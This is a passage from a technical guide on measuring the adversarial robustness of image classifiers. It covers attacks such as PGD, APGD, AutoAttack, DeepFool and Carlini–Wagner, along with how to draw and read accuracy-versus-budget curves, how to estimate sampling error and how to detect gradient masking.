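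It isn't settled which loss is best. Over 43 networks, Croce and Hein's adaptive version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.5% with DLR. But when Sheatsley and colleagues attacked adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of paired comparisons. The first study measured accuracy at one budget and the second measured performance over a whole range, so it makes sense to run both cross-entropy and a margin-based loss such as DLR.

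### APGD and AutoAttack

*Auto-PGD* (APGD), from Croce and Hein, chooses the step size itself. The tester sets only the number of iterations.

1. Start with a step of 2ε, which is long enough to cross the ball at once. Long early steps explore the ball for promising regions.
2. At each iteration, take a PGD step, then mix it with the previous move: 75% of the new step plus 25% of the last one. This momentum smooths out zigzags.
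3. At set checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step. With 100 iterations the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves it if the best loss has not improved since then and the step did not shrink last time.
4. After halving, return to the best point so far and continue from there, so that the shorter steps refine it.

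With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six versions of ordinary PGD on 32 of 43 models. On most of the other 11, PGD worked best with a very large step of 2ε, probably because the gradients were misleading and PGD was acting much like a random search.

*AutoAttack* combines APGD with two other attacks, for four runs in all:

- APGD with cross-entropy, aiming for any wrong label;
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores;
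- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed at the same nine classes;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps a change if the scores move the right way.

The set includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, because the other three attacks can all fail when a model's gradients are useless. On one CIFAR-10 defence with 79.3% accuracy on unperturbed images, FAB flipped no predictions, the two APGD runs left 40.0% and 32.3% of images correctly classified, and Square Attack left 20.4%.

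Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the exception, it was 0.03 points higher than reported, and the original paper had used PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts.

They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. When they gave Square Attack twice the queries and ten restarts on the defence above, accuracy on 500 images fell from about 20% to 8%. The standard version of AutoAttack also needs at least four classes, because targeted DLR uses the four highest scores. A tester with two or three classes has to replace that component.

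AutoAttack works at one budget at a time. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) covers a range of budgets by rerunning it for each ε on 1,024 validation images. This can take a lot of computation. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, count up to 7,566 passes through the model for AutoAttack at a single budget. The tester can avoid many of these passes by starting with the smallest budget and, at each larger one, attacking only the images that withstood the previous attack.

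### Attacks that look for the smallest flip

*DeepFool*, from 2016, treats the network as if it were linear near the current point. For each wrong class k, let mₖ = z_y − zₖ be the score gap to close and let wₖ = ∇zₖ − ∇z_y be the direction that closes it fastest. The estimated ℓ2 distance to that class's boundary is mₖ/‖wₖ‖₂. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest estimate, moves by

(mₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂²) · wₖ,

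and repeats until the label flips.

The linear classifier from the background section, with 3,072 weights of 0.01 and a score of 1.0, has ‖w‖₂ = 0.554. DeepFool reaches the classifier's boundary in one step of length 1.80, which is the true minimum. On a deep network, it stops soon after crossing the boundary without searching for a closer crossing, so its estimates of the minimum distance can be much too large.

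The *Carlini–Wagner attack* (2017) puts the size of the change and the flip into one formula. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − max zᵢ, 0).

The second term equals the margin while the label is right and zero once it is wrong, so after a flip the attack only shrinks δ. If the constant c is too small, the label never flips, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than it needs to be. The attack therefore repeats the whole optimisation for several values of c, which makes it slow. It keeps pixels valid by writing the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w. Sheatsley and colleagues found this change of variables unhelpful, with all 86 of their statistically significant comparisons favouring attacks without it.

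Newer attacks approach the decision boundary from both sides. FAB takes steps like DeepFool's, but each time the label flips, it moves part of the way back towards the original input. DDN (decoupling direction and norm) and FMN (fast minimum-norm) adjust their budget at each step, shrinking it when the current point is misclassified and growing it otherwise.

A single run of any minimum-norm attack gives a distance d(x) for each input, and the tester can use these distances to compute accuracy at any budget without running the attack again. Accuracy under attack at ε is the share of inputs with d(x) > ε, counting d(x) as zero if the classifier mislabels the unperturbed input. If five images have distances of 0, 1.5, 3, 6 and 11 brightness levels, accuracy is 80% at a budget of zero, 60% at 2/255, 40% at 4/255, 20% at 8/255 and zero at 16/255.

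A PGD run shows only whether it found a flip within one ε, so the tester needs one run per budget or a search over ε for each image. Cinà and colleagues start the search at 1/255 in ℓ∞. They double ε after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one of each, then keep testing the midpoint. Suppose PGD can flip an image at 5.3/255 and above. In units of 1/255, the search tries 1, 2, 4 and 8, then 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125. These ten runs locate the threshold to within a sixteenth of a brightness level. With a limit of 2,000 passes per search, each run gets about 100 steps. If a run misses a flip, though, the search moves on to larger budgets and may overestimate the distance.

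Minimum-norm attacks produce images that lie almost exactly on the decision boundary, so rounding the pixels to 256 levels can restore the correct label. For the same reason, Croce and Hein left out FAB, a minimum-norm attack, when they tested classifiers with random components. If the attacker has to deliver an ordinary image file, the tester should round each attacked image, then check its label and the size of its perturbation again.

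### Testing convergence with more steps and restarts

A tester can only tell whether an attack has run long enough by running it longer. At each budget, the tester can run PGD with 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps, keeping the same starting points and a step size proportional to ε, and count the new flips after each doubling. If the last doubling flips three more images out of 1,000, more steps are unlikely to change the result much, but if it flips 40 more, the attack needs more steps.

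Accuracy should fall or stay level as the number of attack steps increases. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies this check to its own defence, on the reasoning that PGD with 100 steps should be stronger than PGD with 20. If accuracy rises, either the attack is losing misclassifications it had already found or randomness in the model is disturbing the test.

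An attack's loss should level off before the tester relies on the result, but it can level off below the highest loss attainable. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on four adversarially trained networks. The runs tended to level off early, at different losses, and APGD always reached a higher loss, so it is worth varying the step size as well as the number of steps. To give APGD more steps, the tester should start a new run with a higher iteration limit, because the limit determines when APGD shrinks its step size.

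Restarting the attack from different starting points can find flips that a single run misses. If only one starting point in twenty leads to a flip, a single run misses it 95% of the time, and ten runs still miss it 60% of the time. The tester counts an input as flipped if any restart flips it, and adds restarts until they stop producing new flips.

Doing all this at every budget on the full test set would take a lot of compute, so most of the effort should go to the verdict budget and the steep part of the curve. A few hundred images are enough to choose the settings, but the final run should use the full test set.

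### Pooling the results

Every perturbation within 2/255 is also within 4/255, so if an attack flips an image at the smaller budget, that image counts as flipped at every larger one, even if the runs at those budgets failed. Without this rule, measured accuracy can rise with the budget, which is impossible for true robust accuracy.

The same logic applies across attacks. One flip is enough, whichever attack finds it, so the tester keeps the smallest distance that any attack found for each input:

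d(x) = min over all attacks a of dₐ(x).

Combining attacks can give a much lower accuracy curve than the best single attack, because different attacks succeed on different inputs. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 network that had 92.8% accuracy without attacks. The four parts of AutoAttack, run separately, left 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2% of images correctly classified. Together they left 29.4%. Averaging the four results would have given 47%, which is not the accuracy under any one attack or under all four together.

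Flips can also count in a norm that the attack wasn't designed for. Every perturbation has a size in every norm, so a tester who saves the altered inputs can measure each perturbation in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. In 21 of 42 comparisons, Sheatsley and colleagues found that steps designed for ℓ∞ did better than steps designed for ℓ2 when they measured perturbation size in ℓ2.

For each input, the tester should save the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label, along with its size, the new label and the attack that found it. Perturbed inputs that break any constraints on the data don't enter the pool.

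### How attacks rank across budgets

Papers that introduce an attack usually show it beating earlier ones, but the papers differ in the models, settings and amounts of computation they use. Two large studies compare attacks under the same conditions and over the whole range of budgets.

Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the inventors' own code. The targets were five CIFAR-10 networks and four for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Every attack got at most 2,000 passes per image. They pooled all the attacks to get the best known distance for each image, and scored each attack by how close its curve came to the pooled one:

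score = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*).

Here A is the area under the attack's curve, A* is the area under the pooled curve, and A₀ is what the area would be if accuracy never fell, up to the budget at which the pooled curve reaches zero. With A₀ = 0.09, A = 0.04 and A* = 0.03, the score is (0.09 − 0.04)/(0.09 − 0.03) = 0.05/0.06, or 83%. The table shows the average scores on CIFAR-10. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

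| Norm | Best attack | Score | One-step gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | not tested |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | 28.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD | 92.9% | 37.9% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD, targeted | 97.6% | 62.9% |

No single attack reached 100% in any norm, which is direct evidence for pooling attacks. None of the top-ranked attacks kept a fixed step size. APGD did well even though it is a fixed-budget attack and needed the search over ε. DeepFool did badly, scoring 40.6% in ℓ2 and 46.8% in ℓ∞ in one library.

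The choice of software mattered about as much as the choice of attack. In ℓ1, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in the ART library, which by default restarted the attack five times and so ran out of passes. But on ImageNet in ℓ∞, the original version scored 39.1% and AdvLib's version scored 97%, apparently because AdvLib used DLR by default and the original used cross-entropy. A tester who runs APGD without checking the loss and the restarts could get a high or a low score.

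Sheatsley and colleagues took eight known attacks apart into components, such as the loss, the optimiser and the random start, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran these on seven datasets: two of network intrusions, one each of phishing sites and malware, and three of images. They also varied the norm and how heavily computing time counted towards an attack's cost, and tested models with and without adversarial training. For each budget they took the lowest accuracy that any one attack achieved, and ranked attacks by the area between their own curve and this envelope. (The envelope is a weaker standard than pooling input by input, because at each budget it uses the results of only one attack.)

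No attack was best at every budget. Rankings in one norm poorly predicted rankings in another, and rankings on CIFAR-10 did not generalize to any other dataset. Adversarial training could also change the rankings substantially. On handwritten digits, with perturbations measured in ℓ2, the ten best attacks against an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against the adversarially trained one.

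Their results also show why a single summary number can mislead. On the digits, DeepFool and FAB reduced accuracy steeply at very small ℓ2 budgets but never brought it below 1%. Ranking attacks by the budget needed to reach 1% accuracy therefore put both behind the Carlini–Wagner attack, even though it was much weaker at small budgets.

The studies seem to disagree, since Cinà and colleagues found a few attacks that did well almost everywhere. This is probably partly because they tested only two image datasets, so their ranking is good evidence about photographs but weak evidence about network traffic or malware. Sheatsley and colleagues tested those kinds of data but did not require that the altered inputs could occur in practice, so their ranking may not hold under realistic constraints.

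### Which attacks to use

AutoAttack is still the usual standard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) says that RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, currently uses it, and *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) calls it the "de facto gold standard". Comparing a classifier with published results requires running AutoAttack at the published budget.

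Minimum-norm attacks are now a serious alternative for a sweep. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) identify σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as consistently better than the rest. Scionis and colleagues build pools of minimum-norm attacks and divide a fixed number of passes among them according to how much each one lowers the curve. Some attacks received only 100 or 200 passes, because running them longer rarely found smaller perturbations.

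The study tested the pools on 13 defences that were not used to choose them. In ℓ2, a pool with 4,000 passes came at least as close to the best known curve as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13. In ℓ1, it did so on eight with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. In ℓ∞, where AutoAttack is strongest, the best result was ten of 13. The research groups behind the study and the benchmark overlap, so an independent comparison would be useful.

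For an image classifier in ℓ∞, a reasonable plan is to run APGD with both cross-entropy and targeted DLR at every budget, add a minimum-norm attack such as FMN to fill in the curve between budgets, and finish with Square Attack on the inputs still classified correctly. In ℓ2, DDN can replace FMN, and in ℓ0 the first choice is σ-zero. Testing a detector for malware or network traffic requires an attack that stays within the domain's constraints, with the plain margin as the loss if there are only two classes. No benchmark has yet ranked these attacks as thoroughly as image attacks, so testers of such detectors should rely more on varying the steps, restarts and losses than on published rankings.

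## Drawing and reading the budget curve

A budget curve plots accuracy under attack, A(ε), on the vertical axis against the perturbation budget, ε, on the horizontal axis. It starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy and falls as larger budgets let the attack change more predictions. The tester reads the pass-or-fail result from the curve's height at the verdict budget. The rest of the curve shows how far the test inputs lie from the decision boundary.

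### The curve as a distribution of distances

As before, d(x) is the minimum perturbation of input x, counted as zero if the label is wrong from the start. The classifier gets x right at budget ε only if d(x) is larger than ε, so

A(ε) = share of inputs with d(x) > ε = 1 − F(ε),

where F(ε) is the share of inputs with d(x) ≤ ε. Statisticians call F the cumulative distribution function of d. The budget curve is therefore one minus the cumulative distribution of the minimum perturbations.

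Since F can only grow with ε, the true curve cannot rise. If a measured curve rises, the tester probably forgot to carry flips forward from smaller budgets to larger ones.

The drop between two budgets a and b, A(a) − A(b), is the share of inputs with a < d(x) ≤ b. The curve is steep where many inputs flip at about the same perturbation size and flat where hardly any flip. If every input lay exactly 5/255 from the boundary, accuracy would be 100% at every budget below 5/255 and zero from 5/255 onward.

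The choice of norm can change this shape. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) draws curves for a classifier with a parabolic decision boundary. Every test point is at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the boundary, so the ℓ2 curve has a single cliff. The ℓ∞ distances vary from point to point, so the ℓ∞ curve comes down in steps. The paper also proves that changing the norm can't change the curve's shape for a linear classifier and only rescales the horizontal axis. For the linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights in the background section, every ℓ2 distance is about 55 times the ℓ∞ distance, so the two curves have the same shape. For a deep network, a cliff in the curve for one norm isn't evidence of a cliff in the curve for another.

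Papers also differ in what they plot. Göpfert and colleagues plot the error, 1 − A(ε), so their curves go up. They also define a *margin curve*, which counts every input whose predicted label changes, whether or not it was originally correct. This curve starts at zero error and needs no true labels, but it leaves out the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Šircelj and Skočaj, in *Accuracy-perturbation Curves for Evaluation of Adversarial Attack and Defence Methods*, plot relative accuracy. They criticise looking only for the budget at which an attack reaches 100% error, because an error rate of 50% is already a serious problem in practice. They also surveyed people, who did better than the classifiers. Where a tester has such data, human accuracy belongs on the same axes as the classifier's curve.

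### Converting accuracy to attack success rate

The attack flips A(0) − A(ε) of all inputs, and it could have flipped at most A(0). Its success rate is therefore

ASR(ε) = (A(0) − A(ε)) / A(0) = 1 − A(ε)/A(0).

The tester can convert an attack success rate back to accuracy with A(ε) = A(0) × (1 − ASR(ε)). This requires the ordinary accuracy, A(0), so readers cannot draw the curve from a paper that gives only success rates. An attack success rate of 89% leaves an accuracy of 10.5% if the classifier started at 95%, and 7.7% if it started at 70%.

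Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) handle this well in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*. They used ℓ∞ budgets from 0.05 to 0.35 to attack a type of classifier that learns from each example only once. Their main results cover only the inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, and an appendix converts these results to shares of the whole test set.

The conversion assumes that inputs mislabelled before the attack still count as wrong under attack. Dong and colleagues compute accuracy from each input's label after the attack, so an attack that happened to correct a mistake would raise accuracy. Setting d(x) to zero for the initially mislabelled inputs removes the problem. The formula also doesn't work for their targeted success rate, because they divide targeted successes by all inputs, not just the ones the classifier originally got right.

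### A worked sweep on handwritten digits

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran a small sweep as a teaching exercise, and their numbers are convenient for practice. They trained a network with two convolutional layers for two epochs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They then attacked all 10,000 test images with FGSM and PGD at six ℓ∞ budgets, measured on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

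The "newly flipped" columns show the drop in accuracy from each budget to the next. For example, PGD accuracy fell from 75.14% at 0.10 to 32.47% at 0.15, so 42.67% of the images flipped between those budgets.

| Budget ε | PGD accuracy | Newly flipped by PGD | FGSM accuracy | Newly flipped by FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% | – | 98.63% | – |
| 0.02 | 97.58% | 1.05% | 97.67% | 0.96% |
| 0.05 | 93.90% | 3.68% | 95.03% | 2.64% |
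| 0.10 | 75.14% | 18.76% | 84.62% | 10.41% |
| 0.15 | 32.47% | 42.67% | 60.20% | 24.42% |
| 0.20 | 6.02% | 26.45% | 27.89% | 32.31% |
| 0.30 | 0.41% | 5.61% | 1.72% | 26.17% |

The PGD column is a histogram of the estimated minimum perturbations. It adds up to 100% when combined with the 1.37% of images that were misclassified from the start and the 0.41% that PGD never flipped. Nearly 70% of the images have an estimated minimum perturbation between 0.10 and 0.20, so this classifier is fairly stable up to about 0.05 and then fails on almost all images within a narrow range.

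The intervals have different widths, so the raw shares can mislead. FGSM flipped 24.42% of images between budgets of 0.10 and 0.15 and 26.17% between 0.20 and 0.30, but the second interval is twice as wide. Per 0.01 of budget, FGSM flipped 4.9% of images in the first interval and 2.6% in the second.

The *median minimum perturbation* is the budget at which accuracy passes 50%. For PGD this happens between 0.10 and 0.15. A straight line between the two points gives

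0.10 + 0.05 × (75.14 − 50) / (75.14 − 32.47) ≈ 0.13.

The same calculation for FGSM gives about 0.17. At a budget of 0.15, PGD's attack success rate is (98.63 − 32.47) / 98.63, or about 67%, and FGSM's is 39%.

The straight line is only a guess about accuracy between the tested budgets. Because a pooled curve can't rise, PGD accuracy at 0.125 must lie between 32.47% and 75.14%, but the data don't narrow it further. A tester whose verdict budget was 0.125 would have to run the attack there. If a minimum-norm attack has given a distance for each image, the curve needs no interpolation because it is a staircase that drops by 1/N at each of the N distances.

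Both attacks ran on the same network, so the gap between their curves comes entirely from the attacks. The gap is 0.09 points at a budget of 0.02, 27.7 points at 0.15 and 1.3 points at 0.30. In the middle of the range, the accuracy measured with FGSM is nearly twice that measured with PGD, but someone who tested only the smallest and largest budgets would conclude that the two attacks work about equally well.

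The PGD curve is probably a little too high as well. The attack took 20 steps of 0.01, which don't reach far enough for any budget above 0.10. This hardly matters at 0.30, where only 0.41% of images were still classified correctly, but more or longer steps might have found more flips at 0.15.

As a simple defence, Hummel and colleagues also took the images that PGD had produced at 0.15, rounded their pixels to 16 brightness levels and classified them again. Accuracy rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. The 46.56% is not a point on the defended classifier's budget curve, because PGD had attacked the network without the defence. To draw that curve, a tester would have to attack the rounding step and the network together.

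### Why one budget cannot rank two classifiers

If one curve lies above another at every budget, its classifier is more robust under that attack. The curves often cross, though, and then the ranking depends on the budget.

Göpfert and colleagues draw curves for a two-class example from earlier work that shows why crossings are common. One strong input feature is always 1 or −1 and agrees with the true class most of the time, say 90%. There are also many weak features, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted by a small amount η towards the true class. One classifier uses only the strong feature, and its accuracy stays at 90% until the ℓ∞ budget reaches 1.

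The other classifier averages the weak features. With 900 of them and η = 0.1, the average has a mean of 0.1 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1/√900, or 0.033. It falls on the wrong side of zero only when it is more than three standard deviations below its mean, so accuracy is 99.9%. An attacker with budget ε can shift every weak feature, and therefore the average, by ε. Accuracy drops to 50% at ε = 0.1 and to 0.1% at ε = 0.2.

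The averaging classifier is more accurate up to a budget of about 0.057 and less accurate beyond it. It gains accuracy by combining many weak signals, and the attacker can reverse all of them at once. Real networks seem to face a similar trade-off. A late-2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unmodified images and 0.00% at 8/255. Nearly every adversarially trained network on the list has lower accuracy than this on unmodified images but higher accuracy at 8/255.

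Curves can cross even when both classifiers have had adversarial training. In 2019 Dong and colleagues compared 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Most of the models had a defence. For each attack they plotted accuracy against budget and against the number of steps or queries. Their benchmark is now mainly of historical interest, because its attacks and defences are old and it predates AutoAttack.

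Two of the CIFAR-10 models had been trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, or about 0.031. One was trained on images attacked with PGD, a method called PGD adversarial training. The other used TRADES, a variant that trains on ordinary images and adds a penalty whenever an attack changes the network's output. Under white-box attacks, the TRADES model was more accurate than the PGD-trained model at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15.

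The two methods had already changed order once at a smaller budget. On unmodified images, PGD training scored 87.3% and TRADES 84.9%. At 8/255, under an attack much like PGD without the random start, PGD training scored 48.3% and TRADES 56.8%. So PGD training led at zero, TRADES led at 8/255 and 0.05, and PGD training led again at 0.15.

The first crossing matters more in practice than the second, because someone who expects few attacks may reasonably prefer the model with higher ordinary accuracy. The second occurs at a budget of 0.15, which is about 38 brightness levels and nearly five times what either model was trained for. According to Carlini and colleagues, most CIFAR-10 pictures become unrecognisable at 0.2. Dong and colleagues concluded that researchers should report whole curves instead of accuracy at one setting.

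### Where the best models on RobustBench stand

The main leaderboard, *RobustBench* (2020), does not follow that advice. It ranks CIFAR-10 models by accuracy at a single ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It uses AutoAttack, as well as attacks adapted to a particular model where outside researchers have found stronger ones. A fixed budget does make hundreds of models easy to compare, and whole curves would have no obvious order.

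The table shows the most robust model on each of the four lists, as *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported them in July 2026. CIFAR-100 has pictures like CIFAR-10's, but in 100 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unmodified images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
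| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

In the late-2020 copy, the best CIFAR-10 model scored 65.87% at 8/255, TRADES scored 53.08% and PGD training scored 44.04%. The record has since risen by about nine points, but the best model still mislabels about a quarter of small photographs after changes of eight brightness levels.

Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard is from 2024, so these standings may be missing later work. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which came out a month earlier, names different models as first on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

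If a tester's verdict budget differs from the leaderboard's, the leaderboard score only bounds a model's accuracy at that budget. The CIFAR-10 leader has 93.6% accuracy on unperturbed images and 75.28% under attack at 8/255, so its accuracy under attack is between those two figures at 2/255 and at most 75.28% at 12/255. A second model with 70% at 8/255 could easily be ahead at 2/255.

Bunzel mainly studies the left end of the curve, where the budget is zero. Papers on adversarial training usually give the trained model's accuracy on unperturbed inputs, but not what the same network would have scored without the training. Over 96 of the 98 models for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, the average loss in this accuracy was 7.6 percentage points compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is the least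 certain because most of those networks had no exact counterpart. For the ten that did, the average loss was 14.0 points. A plot that includes the ordinary network's curve shows this loss as the gap between the two curves at a budget of zero.

### Reducing the curve to one number

People comparing many classifiers usually want one number for each. The simplest is the median minimum perturbation, which has the same unit as the budget and doesn't depend on where the sweep ends, as long as accuracy falls below 50% within the sweep. But it describes only one point on the curve and gives no information about the inputs that flip first, which may matter most in a safety-critical system.

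The *normalised area under the curve* is the average height of the curve between zero and the largest budget, ε_max:

(1/ε_max) × ∫ A(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max.

When only a few budgets have been tested, the tester joins the points with straight lines and adds up the areas under them. Each area is the interval's width times the average of the accuracies at its two ends. In the handwritten digit sweep, the interval from 0.10 to 0.15 adds 0.05 × (0.7514 + 0.3247)/2, or 0.0269. All six intervals add up to 0.130 for PGD, and dividing by 0.30 gives about 43%. For FGSM the result is about 55%.

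The area before the division also equals the mean minimum perturbation, counting every distance above ε_max as ε_max. So the mean for PGD is 0.130, almost the same as the median.

The area depends heavily on ε_max. If Hummel and colleagues had stopped at ε = 0.20, the same PGD results would have given an area of 64% instead of 43%. Two areas are comparable only if they cover the same range of ε in the same norm.

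The choice of grid also adds uncertainty. Since the curve can't rise, using the accuracy at the right end of each interval gives the smallest possible area, and using the accuracy at the left end gives the largest. For the PGD data these limits are 35% and 52%. The interval from 0.10 to 0.15 contributes 7 points of this 17-point gap, and testing one extra budget at 0.125 would halve that contribution.

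Even an exact area can hide a crossing. Here are two invented classifiers:

| Budget | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 96% |
| 2/255 | 65% | 90% |
| 4/255 | 60% | 66% |
| 6/255 | 55% | 28% |
| 8/255 | 50% | 16% |

Classifiers A and B both have an area of exactly 60%. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to two levels, B makes 10 errors per 100 images and A makes 35. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to eight levels, B makes 84 and A makes 50. A has the higher median, at 8/255 against 4.8/255. If the sweep had ended at 4/255, B would have had the larger area, at 86% against 65%. None of these numbers alone is enough to choose between the two classifiers, but anyone who knows the attacker's budget can choose from the table.

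Real results contain the same kind of conflict. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Dong and colleagues tested, one that adds random noise inside the network had a higher median under the PGD-like attack (0.018) than one with certified training (0.016). But at 8/255, the model with random noise had a lower accuracy, 23.5% compared with 34.3%.

*Adversarial hypervolume* also measures an area, but it uses the classifier's confidence instead of its accuracy. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, define it for each input in two steps:

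1. For every size z up to the budget, find the lowest confidence in the true class that a perturbation of that size can produce. If it is negative, replace it with zero.
2. Take the area under this confidence as z goes from zero to the budget.

In one version, confidence is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. If the tester replaces every positive value with 1, the hypervolume becomes the ordinary area under the budget curve. In the other version, confidence is 1 + log p / log m, where p is the probability of the true class and m is the number of classes. With ten classes, p = 0.5 gives 0.70 and p = 0.1 gives zero. An image with p = 0.2 still scores 0.30 even if another class has a probability of 0.3, so this version can give positive scores to images whose predicted labels have already flipped.

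Guo and colleagues run PGD-type attacks at ten equally spaced budgets and use the confidence at the right end of each interval. This makes the estimate slightly too low, with an error inversely proportional to the number of budgets. On one adversarially trained network, the error was negligible with more than ten budgets.

Guo and colleagues argue that hypervolume reveals differences that accuracy does not show, especially between weak defences whose accuracy is close to zero at 8/255. That is a fair point for researchers, but hypervolume is hard to recommend for a pass-or-fail test. One CIFAR-10 network in their results kept 72.4% accuracy at 8/255 and had a hypervolume of 0.702. Another kept only 60.3% and had a higher hypervolume of 0.750, although its accuracy on unmodified images was also lower. They attribute such reversals to lower average confidence in some of the stronger models.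 Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant raises its confidence without moving the decision boundary, so a developer could improve the hypervolume without preventing any flips.

### Sampling error

Each point on the curve is a proportion measured on a limited number of inputs, so it has a margin of error. If a share p of n randomly chosen inputs keep their correct labels, the standard error is

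√(p(1 − p)/n),

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. At 45% accuracy on 100 images, the standard error is 5 points and the interval runs from about 35% to 55%.

This formula fails when the attack flips nothing, because it then gives an error of zero. If the true flip rate is r, the chance of seeing no flips in n inputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. For n = 300 and r = 1%, that chance is about 5%, so seeing no flips in 300 inputs is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when there are no flips, the 95% upper limit on r is 3/n.

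The interval above applies to one budget chosen in advance. A tester who searches the whole curve for where it drops needs a wider band. Because the curve is one minus a cumulative distribution, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives one. With 95% probability, no point of the measured curve is further than √(ln 40 / (2n)) from the curve that the same attack would give on unlimited data.

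| Test inputs | 95% error at one budget (45% accuracy) | 95% error for the whole curve | Highest flip rate compatible with zero flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±13.6 points | 3.0% |
| 300 | ±5.6 points | ±7.8 points | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.3 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±1.4 points | 0.03% |

A curve for a single class uses only that class's inputs, so its sampling error is larger. If none of 30 images of a rare road sign flip, the true flip rate could still be nearly 10%.

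Testing on part of a benchmark has a similar effect. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a fixed set of 2,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR images and left out one of AutoAttack's four components. Its accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's. For a model with 70% accuracy, the result on a random 2,500 images typically differs from the result on the full set by about 0.8 points, so chance alone could explain the gap.

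Testing two classifiers on the same images allows a more precise comparison than the table suggests, because an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Suppose they score 48% and 45% on 1,000 images. If the scores came from separate samples, the 3-point difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points and could easily be chance. But suppose only the first classifier was right on 40 of the images, and only the second on 10. The standard error of the difference is then about √(40 + 10)/1000, or 0.7 points, which gives a margin of about 1.4 points, so the difference is very probably real.

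Repeating the attack does not measure sampling error. Hummel and colleagues ran PGD at a budget of 0.15 from five random starts and got accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. The standard error from using 10,000 test images is 0.47 points, nearly seven times as large. Both are small compared with the 27.7-point gap between FGSM and PGD at the same budget, and testing more images would not have brought FGSM's curve closer to the true one.

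## Checking whether the curve overstates robustness

Testing more inputs reduces the sampling error of a budget curve, but it doesn't reveal flips that the attack failed to find. Missed flips always raise the curve, and there is no formula for how many were missed. The tester can look for results that a working attack could not produce, and can sometimes also prove a lower bound on robust accuracy.

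### How gradient masking raises the curve

A classifier has *masked gradients* if following its gradients fails to find a flip that exists within the budget. The linear classifier from the background section, with 3,072 weights of 0.01 and a score of 1.0, flips at 8.3/255. Suppose its developer adds a final step that rounds the score to the nearest 0.001. Rounding can change the label only if the score is within 0.0005 of zero, so the minimum perturbation stays almost the same. But the rounded score is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. Measured accuracy on this input therefore stays at 100% for every budget, although the true curve still drops at 8.3/255.

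An attack that only queries the score still works. Raising one pixel by 0.2 changes the score by 0.002, which is two steps of the staircase, enough to reveal the sign of that pixel's weight. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, use a similar example to explain why attacks with gradient access don't always beat attacks without it.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the authors identify three ways in which the design of a defence can ruin the gradient:

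- The classifier includes a step with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression. Another example is thermometer encoding, which turns a brightness of 0.66 into six ones and four zeros. A slightly different brightness usually gives the same code.
- The classifier behaves randomly, for example by cropping each image at a random position. The gradient for one crop may be wrong for the next.
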